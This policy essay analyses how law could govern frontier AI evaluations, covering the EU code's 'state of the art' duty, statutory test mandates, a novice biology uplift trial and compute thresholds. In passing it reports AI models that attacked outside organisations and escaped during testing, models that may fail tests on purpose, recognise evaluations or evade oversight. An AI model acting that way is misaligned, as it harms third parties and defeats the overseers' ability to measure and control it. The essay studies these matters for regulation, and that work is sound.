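The Commission may not have the power to punish the attacks, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and both companies' models attacked outside organisations during tests. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity. A Commission official replied that the Commission won't enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects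 the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The Commission likens this to a virus escaping from a laboratory, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the exchange.

Article 55 gives the Commission some support, because it requires developers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its release and use. That is hard to reconcile with a complete exemption for work done before release. But the duty applies to companies that put models on the market, and a court might decide it doesn't cover an experimental model the company never meant to sell. The code is clearer, since its signatories promised to manage systemic risk throughout development. But if Scannell is right, the Commission can't fine a signatory for breaking that promise before release, and Europe would be relying on a voluntary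 commitment for models still in testing.

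## What does "state of the art" mean as a legal test, and who decides when it has moved?

The European code lets developers choose their own tests, but it repeatedly requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art". As researchers find better methods, the duty becomes stricter without anyone amending the text. The drawback is that a developer can't look up the required standard and has to judge where research stands when it releases a model. The AI Office may judge differently.

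### How the code uses the term

The code by Samwald and colleagues defines the state of the art as "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". Best practice means the methods that developers of systemic-risk models accept as the best at the time. A method can therefore be state of the art before most companies have accepted it. The code also uses a looser term, "appropriate", for any measure that is suitable and necessary for its purpose, whether it is best practice, state of the art or newer than both.

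In one of the code's opening principles, signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often have to be at least state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk. Suppose a model is excellent at programming but fails a school biology quiz, even after testers have retrained it to answer as well as it can. The quiz might be enough to show that the model can't guide a novice through making a biological weapon, so the developer could skip an expensive trial with novices. The quiz wouldn't rule out the risk if the model passed, and a failure would prove little if the model might be failing on purpose.

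| Task | Standard in the code |
|---|---|
| Writing the safety plan and keeping it current | State of the art |
| Evaluating the model and drawing out its full ability | At least state of the art |
| Working out how harm could happen, and how probable and severe it would be | At least state of the art |
| Testing whether safeguards work | At least state of the art |
| Running quick benchmarks to show that a model is no more dangerous than an earlier one | At least state of the art |
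| Choosing the safeguards | Appropriate, and robust enough under attack |
| Monitoring the model after release | Appropriate |

The code is stricter about measuring danger than about the choice of safeguards. Even the best safeguard may leave an unacceptable risk, and a developer needs good measurements to find out whether it does. The developer must also record why it relied on a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer alternative, and show the record to the AI Office on request.

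### The reactor at Kalkar

Lawmakers used phrases like "state of the art" long before AI regulation. The best-known analysis of them comes from a German dispute over a nuclear reactor. In December 1972 the authorities granted a first construction permit for a fast breeder reactor at Kalkar in North Rhine-Westphalia. This type of reactor produces plutonium as it runs. The owner of a farm within a mile of the site sued. German law allowed a licence only if the applicant took every necessary precaution in light of existing science and technology. An appeal court thought parliament should have set more concrete criteria for such a dangerous machine and referred the question to the country's highest court.

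In *Kalkar Case 1* (1978), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the statute and described three ways a law can refer to technical knowledge, each more demanding than the last.

| Wording in the law | What officials have to establish | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Generally recognised rules of technology | What most practising technicians accept | Lags behind new technology |
| State of the art | What the most advanced methods are, even if the profession hasn't yet accepted them or confirmed them in practice | Agencies and courts find the facts harder to establish and assess |
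| State of science and technology | What the latest science shows to be necessary | The necessary precaution may not exist yet |

Kalkar's licence fell under the last of these. According to *Constitution and laws*, published by the German environment ministry (BMUV), an applicant could not get a licence if a precaution was scientifically necessary but not yet technically possible.

The judges thought that a fixed safety standard, if parliament could write one at all, would hold back both technical development and protection, and they called rigid rules a "regression at the expense of safety". Open wording gave citizens "dynamic protection", because the precautions had to improve as knowledge did. They admitted that open wording left agencies and courts to fill in what the legislature had omitted, but they accepted some legal uncertainty where the alternative was impractical rules or none.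 They also held that the acceptable probability of an accident must fall as the possible harm becomes more serious.

In the AI code, "best practice" resembles the lowest German level because it depends on what the industry accepts. "State of the art" resembles the middle level, although the mention of research brings it closer to the highest. The highest level can stop a project, and the code has a similar rule elsewhere, in the promise not to proceed with a model unless its risks are acceptable. A developer must therefore hold back a model if its safeguards are inadequate, even if they are the best in the world.

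However, Kalkar gives limited support to vague AI rules. The court decided how much the German constitution allowed parliament to leave open, not how well open wording works. The reactor also needed a licence, so an official had to apply the wording to it before anyone could build it, whereas an AI developer needs no such approval.

A later climate case raises a further difficulty. The Federal Constitutional Court refused to accept dynamic protection as a reason for parliament not to legislate, because the challenge was to make protective developments possible as well as to keep pace with them. Frontier AI may have the same problem. Companies will make models more capable whatever the law does, but methods for testing and controlling those models may not improve as quickly. A duty to use the best available test for a hidden danger gives weak protection if that test is poor.

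### A benchmark that officials publish

EU law on industrial pollution also has a moving standard, called "best available techniques". The 1996 directive, quoted in *Best Available Techniques (BAT)*, defined it as the "most effective and advanced stage" of an industry's methods that is practically suitable as a basis for emission limits. The EU publishes reference documents and formal conclusions on these techniques, so a cement works doesn't have to work out for itself what that stage is. MTR Legal's *Legal Lexicon* lists both alongside the 2010 directive on industrial emissions.

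Governments, industry and environmental groups contribute information to the reference documents, and the Commission then adopts the conclusions. The conclusions usually include the emission levels a plant can achieve with the best techniques, and authorities use those levels when setting a plant's limits. A technique counts as available only if the industry can use it under economically and technically viable conditions. Existing plants have four years to comply after the Commission publishes new conclusions for their main activity.

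A plant operator therefore has a written standard and a deadline for meeting it, unlike an AI developer. But four years would be far too long for frontier AI, given that ChatGPT was only days old in December 2022. Pollution officials can also measure what comes out of a chimney and compare working plants, while AI officials would have to compare methods for estimating the risk of attacks that haven't happened.

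German practice in computer security is less formal. BSI's *Implementing the "state of the art"*, from the federal cybersecurity agency, explains that a company can identify the state of the art from national and international standards or from examples proven in practice. The agency doesn't think anyone can describe it conclusively for every case. The industry association TeleTrusT publishes a guide for companies, which it completely revised in October 2025, according to Euro Security's *TeleTrusT publishes updated guide 'State of the Art in IT Security'* (2025). A similar guide for AI evaluations could appear much faster than an official conclusion. If the developers wrote it, though, they would be describing the standard by which the AI Office judges them.

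### When one company finds a better test

Suppose Company A publishes a new elicitation method for biology. With A's old method, novices using its model completed 4% more laboratory tasks than novices without it. With the new method the figure is 10%, so the old one had missed six percentage points. A's three rivals all treat 10% as the point at which the danger requires stronger safeguards. Each has tested its model with the old method and added a margin of three points for ability that the testers might have missed. (All the figures are invented.)

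| Rival | Status of its model | Measured result | With the three-point margin | If the old method missed six points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | Not yet released | 5% | 8% | 11% |
| C | On the market | 5% | 8% | 11% |
| D | On the market | 1% | 4% | 7% |

Company B has the clearest duty. Its evaluations before release must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, so it has to try A's method or show that its own works as well. This duty applies even before other companies adopt the method, because the state of the art goes beyond what those companies accept. But B can check whether A's claim is true. The method might rely on a quirk of A's model and do nothing for B's, in which case B should record what it tried and carry on.

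The code sets no grace period for B. If A published the method on Monday and B planned to release on Tuesday, it would be unreasonable to expect B to have used it. After six months, B would have little excuse. The code treats 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations, which suggests that a delay of a month or two could be reasonable and that B would need to explain a much longer one. That is only an inference, and the AI Office might not draw it.

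Company C has already released its model, but the code includes a material improvement in evaluation methods among its example reasons for updating the report to the AI Office. C's margin now looks too small, so it should test the model again within a reasonable time. If the result is above 10%, C has to strengthen the safeguards or restrict access, and withdraw the model if necessary.

D's result, by contrast, would stay below 10% even if its old method had missed six points, so D could reasonably leave its report alone. It can also skip the usual six-monthly update if the model hasn't changed. A new method can therefore become the minimum for every new model without anyone having to retest every old one.

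Suppose A's method uses €5 million of computing each time. In an American negligence case, that cost would count as part of the burden of the precaution. The EU's data protection law likewise lists implementation costs next to the state of the art when it describes the security measures companies owe. The AI code doesn't give cost as a reason to use weaker elicitation, but it does require scrutiny in proportion to the risk, which helps D much more than B or C. Small companies can simplify some of their reporting and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluations, but they get no express exemption from state-of-the-art elicitation. A rival could avoid the expense by finding a cheaper method that works equally well.

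The case is harder if A never publishes its method, because B can't be at fault for failing to use it. A would struggle to justify using a weaker method in its own safety tests, and it must tell the AI Office how it drew out its model's abilities. Officials might therefore know that B's tests are inadequate but be unable to explain why, because they must protect A's confidential information. They could ask B for more evidence, or publish guidance that is too general to reveal the method. The code encourages developers to share evaluation methods, but it does not oblige A to share this one. A also has a commercial reason to keep the method secret if it makes models more useful.

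### Who decides that the state of the art has moved

The AI Office has the most direct authority. It can reject a developer's explanation, and the Commission can then order changes or impose a fine. A company could challenge the decision in court, but judges may be reluctant to settle a scientific dispute. In a 1985 ruling on a nuclear plant at Wyhl, Germany's Federal Administrative Court held that judges should not replace the executive's assessment of disputed science with their own, according to a pleading from IPPNW, a doctors' group that campaigns against nuclear weapons. If EU judges took the same view of AI evaluations, the AI Office's assessment would usually stand.

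To use that authority, the AI Office has to notice when research has moved. The code's chairs and vice-chairs doubted that it could. In their July 2025 statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they praised the office's staff but said that, because of constant deadlines, following the frontier had become "nobody's job". They wanted a dedicated foresight unit with strong technical experience. The Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026, about new models becoming harder to monitor, suggest that someone there now follows at least part of the research.

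Changing the code's text is slower. The European Commission's *General FAQ* provides for a review at least every two years, so one is due by July 2027, and allows the AI Office to issue guidance in the meantime. The chairs had asked for emergency updates that could take effect immediately in rare cases. Under the FAQ's procedure, signatories receive a proposed update to consider and an invitation to sign the new version. They can withdraw from the code at any time.

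These companies have some power over the wording but much less over the standard. A developer that signed in 2025 promised to use whatever methods are state of the art when it tests a model, including methods invented after it signed. If it withdrew, the AI Act would still require evaluations that reflect the state of the art. The Commission suggests that companies outside the code compare their measures with the code's, and warns that such companies may receive more requests for information.

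The signatories also set up their own forum, the Signatory Taskforce, to apply the code consistently. The AI Office chairs it, as the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains. At the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, the AI Office presented ways to assess a released model's risks using data about how people use it, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Such presentations can spread a good method quickly, but they can't by themselves make it compulsory. Neither of CADE's two accounts of the meeting records any decision on what counts as state of the art.

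Standards bodies could define the term more precisely by writing a harmonised standard. But a standard contains what a committee can agree on, so in German terms it would tend towards the generally recognised rules of technology. It could also be out of date by the time the committee finished.

For now, the leading companies probably have the most influence over the state of the art, since they run the most advanced evaluations and publish many of the methods. A university or government institute could also advance it, because the code's definition covers relevant research from anywhere. Outsiders are at a disadvantage mainly because they often can't test their methods on the newest models.

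### Climbing too high or sinking too low

A developer might fear that the legal standard will rise without limit, because every published improvement could become the new minimum. A company that spends heavily on safety research would then keep adding to its own obligations, and a small developer might spend more on tests than on its model.

The code's allowances for low risks, simple methods and models no more dangerous than earlier ones limit that rise. The code also doesn't require developers to run every test in the literature, and meeting the state of the art can become cheaper if a better test replaces three old ones. The more serious problem for developers is that they don't know how soon after publication a new method becomes compulsory. The AI Office could largely solve this by publishing dated guidance on important methods and giving developers a fixed period to adopt them.

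The opposite worry is that the benchmark will fall to the common practice of a few firms. The chairs assumed that the code's safety chapter would cover only about 5 to 15 companies. Best practice is what such companies accept, so they could lower it by all doing less. The state of the art is better protected because it doesn't depend on their acceptance. If every company stopped using A's elicitation method, researchers would still know that it worked, and the AI Office could still insist on it. American negligence law similarly allows a court to find a whole industry careless.

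The code's drafters initially required more than companies were already doing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the safety chapter with industry practice and concluded that it set a minimum standard "far beyond current industry practices". CSET also expected safety to improve meaningfully if companies adopted the code widely. The comparison doesn't show whether practice has since caught up with the code, or whether officials will accept less than the text requires.

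Competition is the most obvious way the standard could fall. Some companies' safety plans contain "marginal-risk" clauses, which CADE describes as covering cases where a developer might change its approach because competitors are releasing increasingly capable but potentially unsafe models. Suppose a company has promised to hold back any model that helps novices complete over 10% more laboratory tasks, and a rival releases a model that helps them complete 15% more. The company could argue that its own model, at 14%, adds almost no danger because an attacker could already use the rival's. A third company could then cite both models to make the same argument.

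The argument has some merit, because holding back a model may achieve little if a rival's similar model is available to every attacker. But two dangerous models give attackers two sets of safeguards to try, and the company has a strong interest in believing that its release makes no difference. At the July meeting the AI Office insisted that developers should use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Under the code's own, stricter rule for comparing models, a developer can treat an earlier model as a safe point of comparison only if there are no reasonable grounds to think that model's risks are unacceptable.

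Research can show that one elicitation method finds more than another, and that remains known even if companies ignore it. But no experiment can show that 10% is the right limit and 15% the wrong one, so the AI Office has little to compare a developer's limit with except other developers' limits. If they all moved from 10% to 15%, a plan that said 15% would no longer stand out.

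## Would writing specific AI evaluations into law freeze an immature science?

A legislature could settle the choice between 10% and 15% by writing a test and a pass mark into the statute. Every developer would then know the limit, and none could raise its limit because a rival had. But the legislature would have to find a test good enough to be legally binding, and that test would stay in force while models and testing methods changed.

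A test that decides whether a company may release a model has to meet higher demands than one researchers use to rank models. It has to be valid, meaning the score reflects the danger the law is about. It has to be repeatable, so that two competent teams get roughly the same result from the same model. The pass mark should correspond to some level of harm, and neither the developer nor the model should be able to pass by gaming the test. METR (2024) added practical conditions that tests of autonomous AI systems should meet if companies are to base commitments on those tests. Testers should be able to specify the test in advance, score it mostly objectively and let outsiders check it, and a small team should be able to finish it in about a month for a few million dollars.

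### Do the tests measure the danger?

Most AI evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 53.4% of the articles gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it claimed to, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Where the articles defined what they were measuring, nearly half of the definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness".

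These were academic benchmarks on many subjects, so the figures don't directly describe the tests that developers use for dangerous abilities. But a legislature that wanted a ready-made public test would mostly have to choose from benchmarks like these, and it might not find one for the danger that concerned it. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) used a language model to match 194,955 questions from widely used benchmarks to the risks that EU law covers. According to *Measurement Without Validity* (2026), none of the questions tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy itself or develop AI on its own. The count left out developers' and government institutes' private tests, and researchers may have filled some of the gaps since.

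In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, Vanschoren (2025) calls cybersecurity testing quite mature but says tests for harmful manipulation and loss of control are at an early stage. A legislature could therefore find a credible test for hacking sooner than one for loss of control.

### 153 novices in a laboratory

In biology, a model can do very well on written tests and still be of little help to a beginner at the bench. By 2025 the leading models were outscoring experts on benchmarks about laboratory protocols and troubleshooting. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) essentially ran a real version of the invented novice test. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them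 access to a fully equipped laboratory in Massachusetts for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025.

The participants worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks began with measuring small volumes of liquid and included growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Participants received safety training and a goal for each task, but no instructions on how to reach it. The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

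The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 with models did so (5.2%), and five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, though even this just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The group with models also got further through the procedures, leading at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. When the researchers later pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model multiplied a novice's chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that models lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

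The trial found no significant difference between the groups, but it could have missed a substantial benefit from the models. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would finish the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is still decent evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not transform what novices could do in a laboratory. The trial also left out some difficulties a real attacker would face, such as obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory.

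If a statute had applied the invented limit, which forbids release when the helped group does over 10% better, the models would have passed on the main measure, where the helped group did slightly worse. They would have failed on growing cells alone, where the helped group led by 13.5 percentage points, and on the pooled estimate, although that estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect. The legislature would have had to choose between these measures before anyone had seen a result, and its choice would have decided whether the companies could release their models.

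Even the people who designed the trial had to adjust it as they went. On the second day they added an easier standard for the first task because so few participants were meeting the original one. After the trial, but before they knew which group was which, they lowered the amount of virus that counted as success. Researchers can reasonably make such changes if they disclose them, but a legislature can't amend a statute in the middle of a test. The trial also took twice the 20 business days that the European code treats as enough for most evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, so participants didn't have the same models throughout.

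Tests on a computer gave a very different impression. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) compared novices with and without models on eight sets of biology problems relevant to biosecurity, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. The models alone often did better than the novices using them.

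The two multiples, 1.4 and 4.16, measure different things, but a legislature that relied on the computer test would have been far more alarmed than one that relied on the laboratory. It isn't obvious which would have been right. Hong and colleagues suspect that text is a poor way to teach hands-on skills (both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource) and that novices don't know what to ask. About 40% of the novices with access to models never uploaded a photograph. But novices may get better at using models, and models have improved a great deal since 2025, so the computer test could be the better guide to the future.

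*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluations should measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm, compared with conventional tools. A pass mark should be based on this measure, because a model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds little danger. The measure doesn't settle how much help is too much, and Hong and colleagues note that researchers have no agreed answer even for novices.

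### One model, many scores

A model's score also depends heavily on how the test is run. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) cites research in which changing the order of multiple-choice answers moved accuracy by 13% to 75%. In other research, accuracy fell by about 25 percentage points when models had to write an answer instead of choosing one. A statute could deal with this by prescribing the format, but it might not prescribe the one that best reveals the danger.

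The amount of computation a model may use during the test is harder to prescribe. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks with far larger budgets than usual, measured in tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). They let the models submit answers repeatedly.

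| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
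| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the mathematics figure rests on only 12 problems. Still, a gain of 12 points could easily push a model over a legal limit. The UK AI Security Institute, where the researchers work, had also tested ten models on hacking challenges with budgets of up to 50 million tokens. All ten were still improving at the top of that range, so even that budget was too small to measure the most they could do.

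Newer models usually made better use of the large budgets. A test with a budget that seemed adequate when the legislature chose it could therefore underestimate each new generation of models by more than the previous one, even if every developer ran the test honestly and exactly as written.

### What 50 failures prove

Suppose a law says that a model passes if it fails at a dangerous task in 50 independent attempts. Let *p* be the model's true success rate under the conditions of the test. The chance that it fails all 50 times is (1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup>. To find the highest success rate that a clean run leaves open at 95% confidence, set that chance equal to 5%:

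(1 − *p*)<sup>50</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/50</sup> ≈ 0.058.

A model that succeeds 5.8% of the time, or about once in 17 attempts, would still pass this test one time in 20. Models with lower success rates would pass more often.

| True success rate | Chance of passing (no success in 50 attempts) | Chance of at least one success in 100 later attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | Almost 100% |
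| 5.8% | 5% | 99.7% |
| 1% | 61% | 63% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 10% |

The model in the third row will probably pass, but someone who then tries the task 100 times will probably succeed at least once. To rule out a success rate of 1% with the same confidence, testers would need 299 attempts without a success, and to rule out 0.1%, 2,995. A computer can run that many attempts at a hacking task, but running 2,995 eight-week laboratory projects is impractical.

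A legal "pass" would therefore mean only that the test would probably have caught a model with a success rate above about 6%, on this task, with these prompts, tools and budget. The model might still be able to do the task. The calculation also assumes that later attempts resemble the ones in the test. If an attacker finds a much better prompt, the success rate could be far higher, and repeating the original prompt a thousand more times would not have revealed it. The American standards agency NIST has published statistical methods that measure this kind of uncertainty more precisely, and tried them on 22 leading models. But statistics can't determine whether a 6% success rate is tolerable, because that depends on the task.

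### Models that recognise a test, and tests that wear out

A developer can tune its model to a known test, as carmakers did with emissions tests, and the model may also be able to tell that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could distinguish evaluations from real use, using records of AI conversations and coding sessions, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork. A score of 0.89 means that, given one record of each kind, the model would rate the evaluation as more test-like 89% of the time. In each of the three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest.

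This shows that models can recognise tests when asked to, but not that they behave differently as a result. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites one study in which reasoning models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also reports that an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment of one model's alignment (whether it behaves as intended) because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. Researchers have also observed models evading oversight in experiments. A statute that allowed only a pass or a fail would give evaluators no way to report that a test didn't work.

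Tests also become less useful as they age. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score so similarly that it can no longer reliably distinguish them. Of the 60 benchmarks in the study, 29 were highly saturated. The share was already 43% among those less than two years old, and 55% among those over five. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated. Keeping the questions private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to show that secrecy doesn't help.

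The effect of saturation on a law would depend on what the test measures. If a law requires models to score below a limit on a test of dangerous knowledge, and every new model scores near the top, the law bans them all or officials stop enforcing it. A law that sets a minimum score on a test of good behaviour no longer requires anything once every new model meets it. In both cases, regulators can no longer use the test to identify which models to worry about.

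### How a legal test could freeze the science

The worry about freezing goes further than a single test becoming obsolete, because the law might also slow the search for a replacement. The argument runs as follows:

1. The legislature writes the best test available at the time into the statute.
2. Developers optimise for that test, because it decides whether they can release their models.
3. Someone invents a better test, but running it earns a developer no legal credit. It costs money and may turn up a reason to delay a release.
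4. Developers invest less in measurement, so fewer people build better tests, and the legislature has little to choose from when it finally revises the law.

Developers would almost certainly optimise for a test with this much at stake. The benchmark study found that older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, which fits that prediction, but the trend was weak and the researchers say their analysis doesn't identify the cause. Developers would get no legal credit for better tests if the law required only that they pass the named one. That problem mostly disappears if the law also requires them to look for other dangers or lets them use a better method instead.

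The predicted fall in investment is the least certain part of the argument. Developers have other reasons to measure what their models can do, including sales, the risk of a negligence claim and the concerns of their staff, and government institutes have their own budgets. No one has observed such a fall in frontier AI, because California, New York, Illinois and the EU have avoided naming a test for dangerous abilities. The argument is more convincing for such tests, which companies already have some reason to avoid.

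### Three replies

Supporters of a mandate can argue that it would encourage investment in testing. If every developer has to run evaluations before each release, specialist firms can make a living from them, and a flaw in a compulsory test will attract far more attention than a flaw in an academic one. Governments can also build tests themselves. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a new American programme that tests models on data they have not seen, beginning with models that handle images as well as text.

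But developers would be the main customers for these tests, and a developer that wants to release a model would prefer a cheap test that it can pass. A mandate would create demand for better tests only if they counted under the law. Vanschoren recommends that authorities consider updating safety benchmarks every six months, let better methods replace older ones as they emerge, and help fund new tests. Under those conditions the mandate could speed up the science, whereas a statute that only named one test would probably slow it down.

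Another reply is that a weak test may be better than none. A model that succeeds at the dangerous task 10% of the time would pass the 50-attempt test only about once in 200 tries, so even a crude test would stop the most blatant cases. This is a good argument for attaching consequences to failure, but not for treating a pass as proof of safety. If passing protected a company from liability, or persuaded officials to stop looking, the test could do more harm than no test. Governor Newsom similarly warned that SB 1047 could create a false sense of security. A crude test can also block a harmless model just because the model can answer some textbook biology questions.

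Finally, the law can require a developer to explain its evaluations without choosing them. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that regulation require developers to identify and justify the assumptions behind their tests. For example, a developer would have to explain why it thinks it has considered all the important threats, why its tasks are a fair substitute for the real danger, and whether it tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities. This avoids most of the freeze because developers can still adopt better tests, which make their explanations easier to defend.

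Barnett and Thiergart concede that developers can't currently justify many of these assumptions well. An honest developer would sometimes have to admit that it doesn't know whether its test works, and a rule that only requires explanations doesn't settle whether it may then release the model. Such a rule would still improve on current practice. The Future of Life Institute compared what eight developers had disclosed about elicitation for models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It found descriptions from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but marked Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba "Not Mentioned". Those five could have described their elicitation, or said they did none, without any scientific advance.

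### What a law could specify now

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge" and asked for comments on draft voluntary guidance. By July, NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies with members from nine countries and the EU, had agreed on some advice. Its *Best Practice* (2026) tells evaluators to define what they are measuring, justify their choice of tasks, record each change to the procedure and check automated grading against human judgement.

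The advice covers only tests that a computer can grade. It leaves out the tests that matter most for catastrophic risk: those of AI agents, safeguards, how a model tends to behave and how much it helps people. It also doesn't cover how to interpret the results, so it doesn't help set a pass mark. The UK AI Security Institute writes separately that the field still needs to establish shared elicitation practices.

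These limits are a reasonable guide to what a legislature could specify today.

| Part of an evaluation | Stable enough to specify? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The danger, and why the tasks represent it | Yes | Any sound test needs this, whatever its method |
| A record of the model version, prompts, tools, budget and number of attempts | Yes | Nobody can interpret or repeat a score without it |
| Results at several budgets, with their uncertainty | Yes, for automated tests | The methods exist, and a single score can hide a large gain |
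| A check of automated grading against human judgement | Yes | Government evaluators already agree on it |
| Signs that the model recognised the test | As something to report, not as a limit | Questions that detect recognition well in one model can fail in another |
| A comparison group in trials with people | Yes, but not the tasks or the measure of success | The result can depend on which measure the law picks |
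| A named benchmark or a fixed budget | No | Benchmarks saturate, and newer models gain more from larger budgets |
| A pass mark that permits release | No | No agreed method connects a score to a level of harm |

This largely supports Schuett and colleagues, who wanted to keep evaluation methods abstract but thought that reporting rules could be quite specific. A legislature could still set a limited kind of pass mark, under which a single success in the 50 attempts would oblige the developer to investigate further before release. A developer with no successes would have to report the number of attempts, the conditions and the success rate of up to 5.8% that the result does not rule out, rather than just writing that its model had passed.

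## What happens when a law fixes a number or a test?

American and European legislators have set thresholds for the computation used in training, which is 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the EU's AI Act and 10<sup>26</sup> in California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They haven't written tests for dangerous abilities into law, which are harder to measure than computation. China has gone further by prescribing tests, with sample sizes and pass marks, though mostly for the content of a chatbot's answers.

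### Why legislators count operations

By a common approximation, training takes about six operations for each parameter that a model uses (parameters are the numbers it learns) and each token of text. A model that uses 450 billion parameters and learns from 27 trillion tokens therefore needs about

6 × (4.5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (2.7 × 10<sup>13</sup>) ≈ 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations,

which is over the European threshold and under the Californian one.

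A developer can estimate how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but it can't test a model that doesn't exist yet. The legislature valued this ability to know in advance, as the text of SB 53 in AGORA shows. When the state reviews the threshold, it has to consider whether companies can tell in advance if they are covered, whether the definition is simple to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The legislature also wanted to track the most advanced systems "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". A single compute threshold could achieve both aims as long as the biggest training runs produced the most capable models and only rich companies could afford them.

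In 2025 the expected problem was that the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would become too strict. The law firm Orrick pointed out in its guide *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that more models could cross it as computing technology advanced and investment continued. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he had worried instead that the threshold would miss smaller models that might be just as dangerous, but he later signed SB 53 with the same threshold.

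### Frontier models below the threshold

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026) that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used under 10<sup>26</sup> operations. This was because better algorithms had driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. According to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), by the Chinese technology publication 机器之心, Kaplan thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any training run above 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

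SB 53 counts any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification along with the original training run, so Anthropic's models might have been over the limit if Kaplan's figure had covered only that run. But according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has clarified that the figure includes the later stages, so counting them doesn't put the models over the threshold.

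The two laws differ more over synthetic data, which is training data generated by another model. In a hypothetical case, a company uses 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train a large model that it never releases. It uses another 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> to generate text with that model, and 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> to train a smaller model on the text. SB 53 doesn't mention synthetic data, so the smaller model most naturally counts as 6 × 10<sup>25</sup>. A recital to the EU's AI Act does include the generation of synthetic data, which brings the total to 8 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Neither text clearly includes the computation used to train the large model, although much of the smaller model's ability comes from that training.

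The company in this example would still be a frontier developer in California, because its unreleased model is over the threshold. Anthropic may be in a similar position. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Kaplan's statement is consistent with the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10<sup>26</sup>. But SB 53 requires a framework and transparency reports only for models above the threshold. For models below it, the statute only encourages developers to report critical safety incidents. If such a model escaped its developer's control and someone died, SB 53 would not require a report. A company that kept every model below the threshold would have no obligations under the law.

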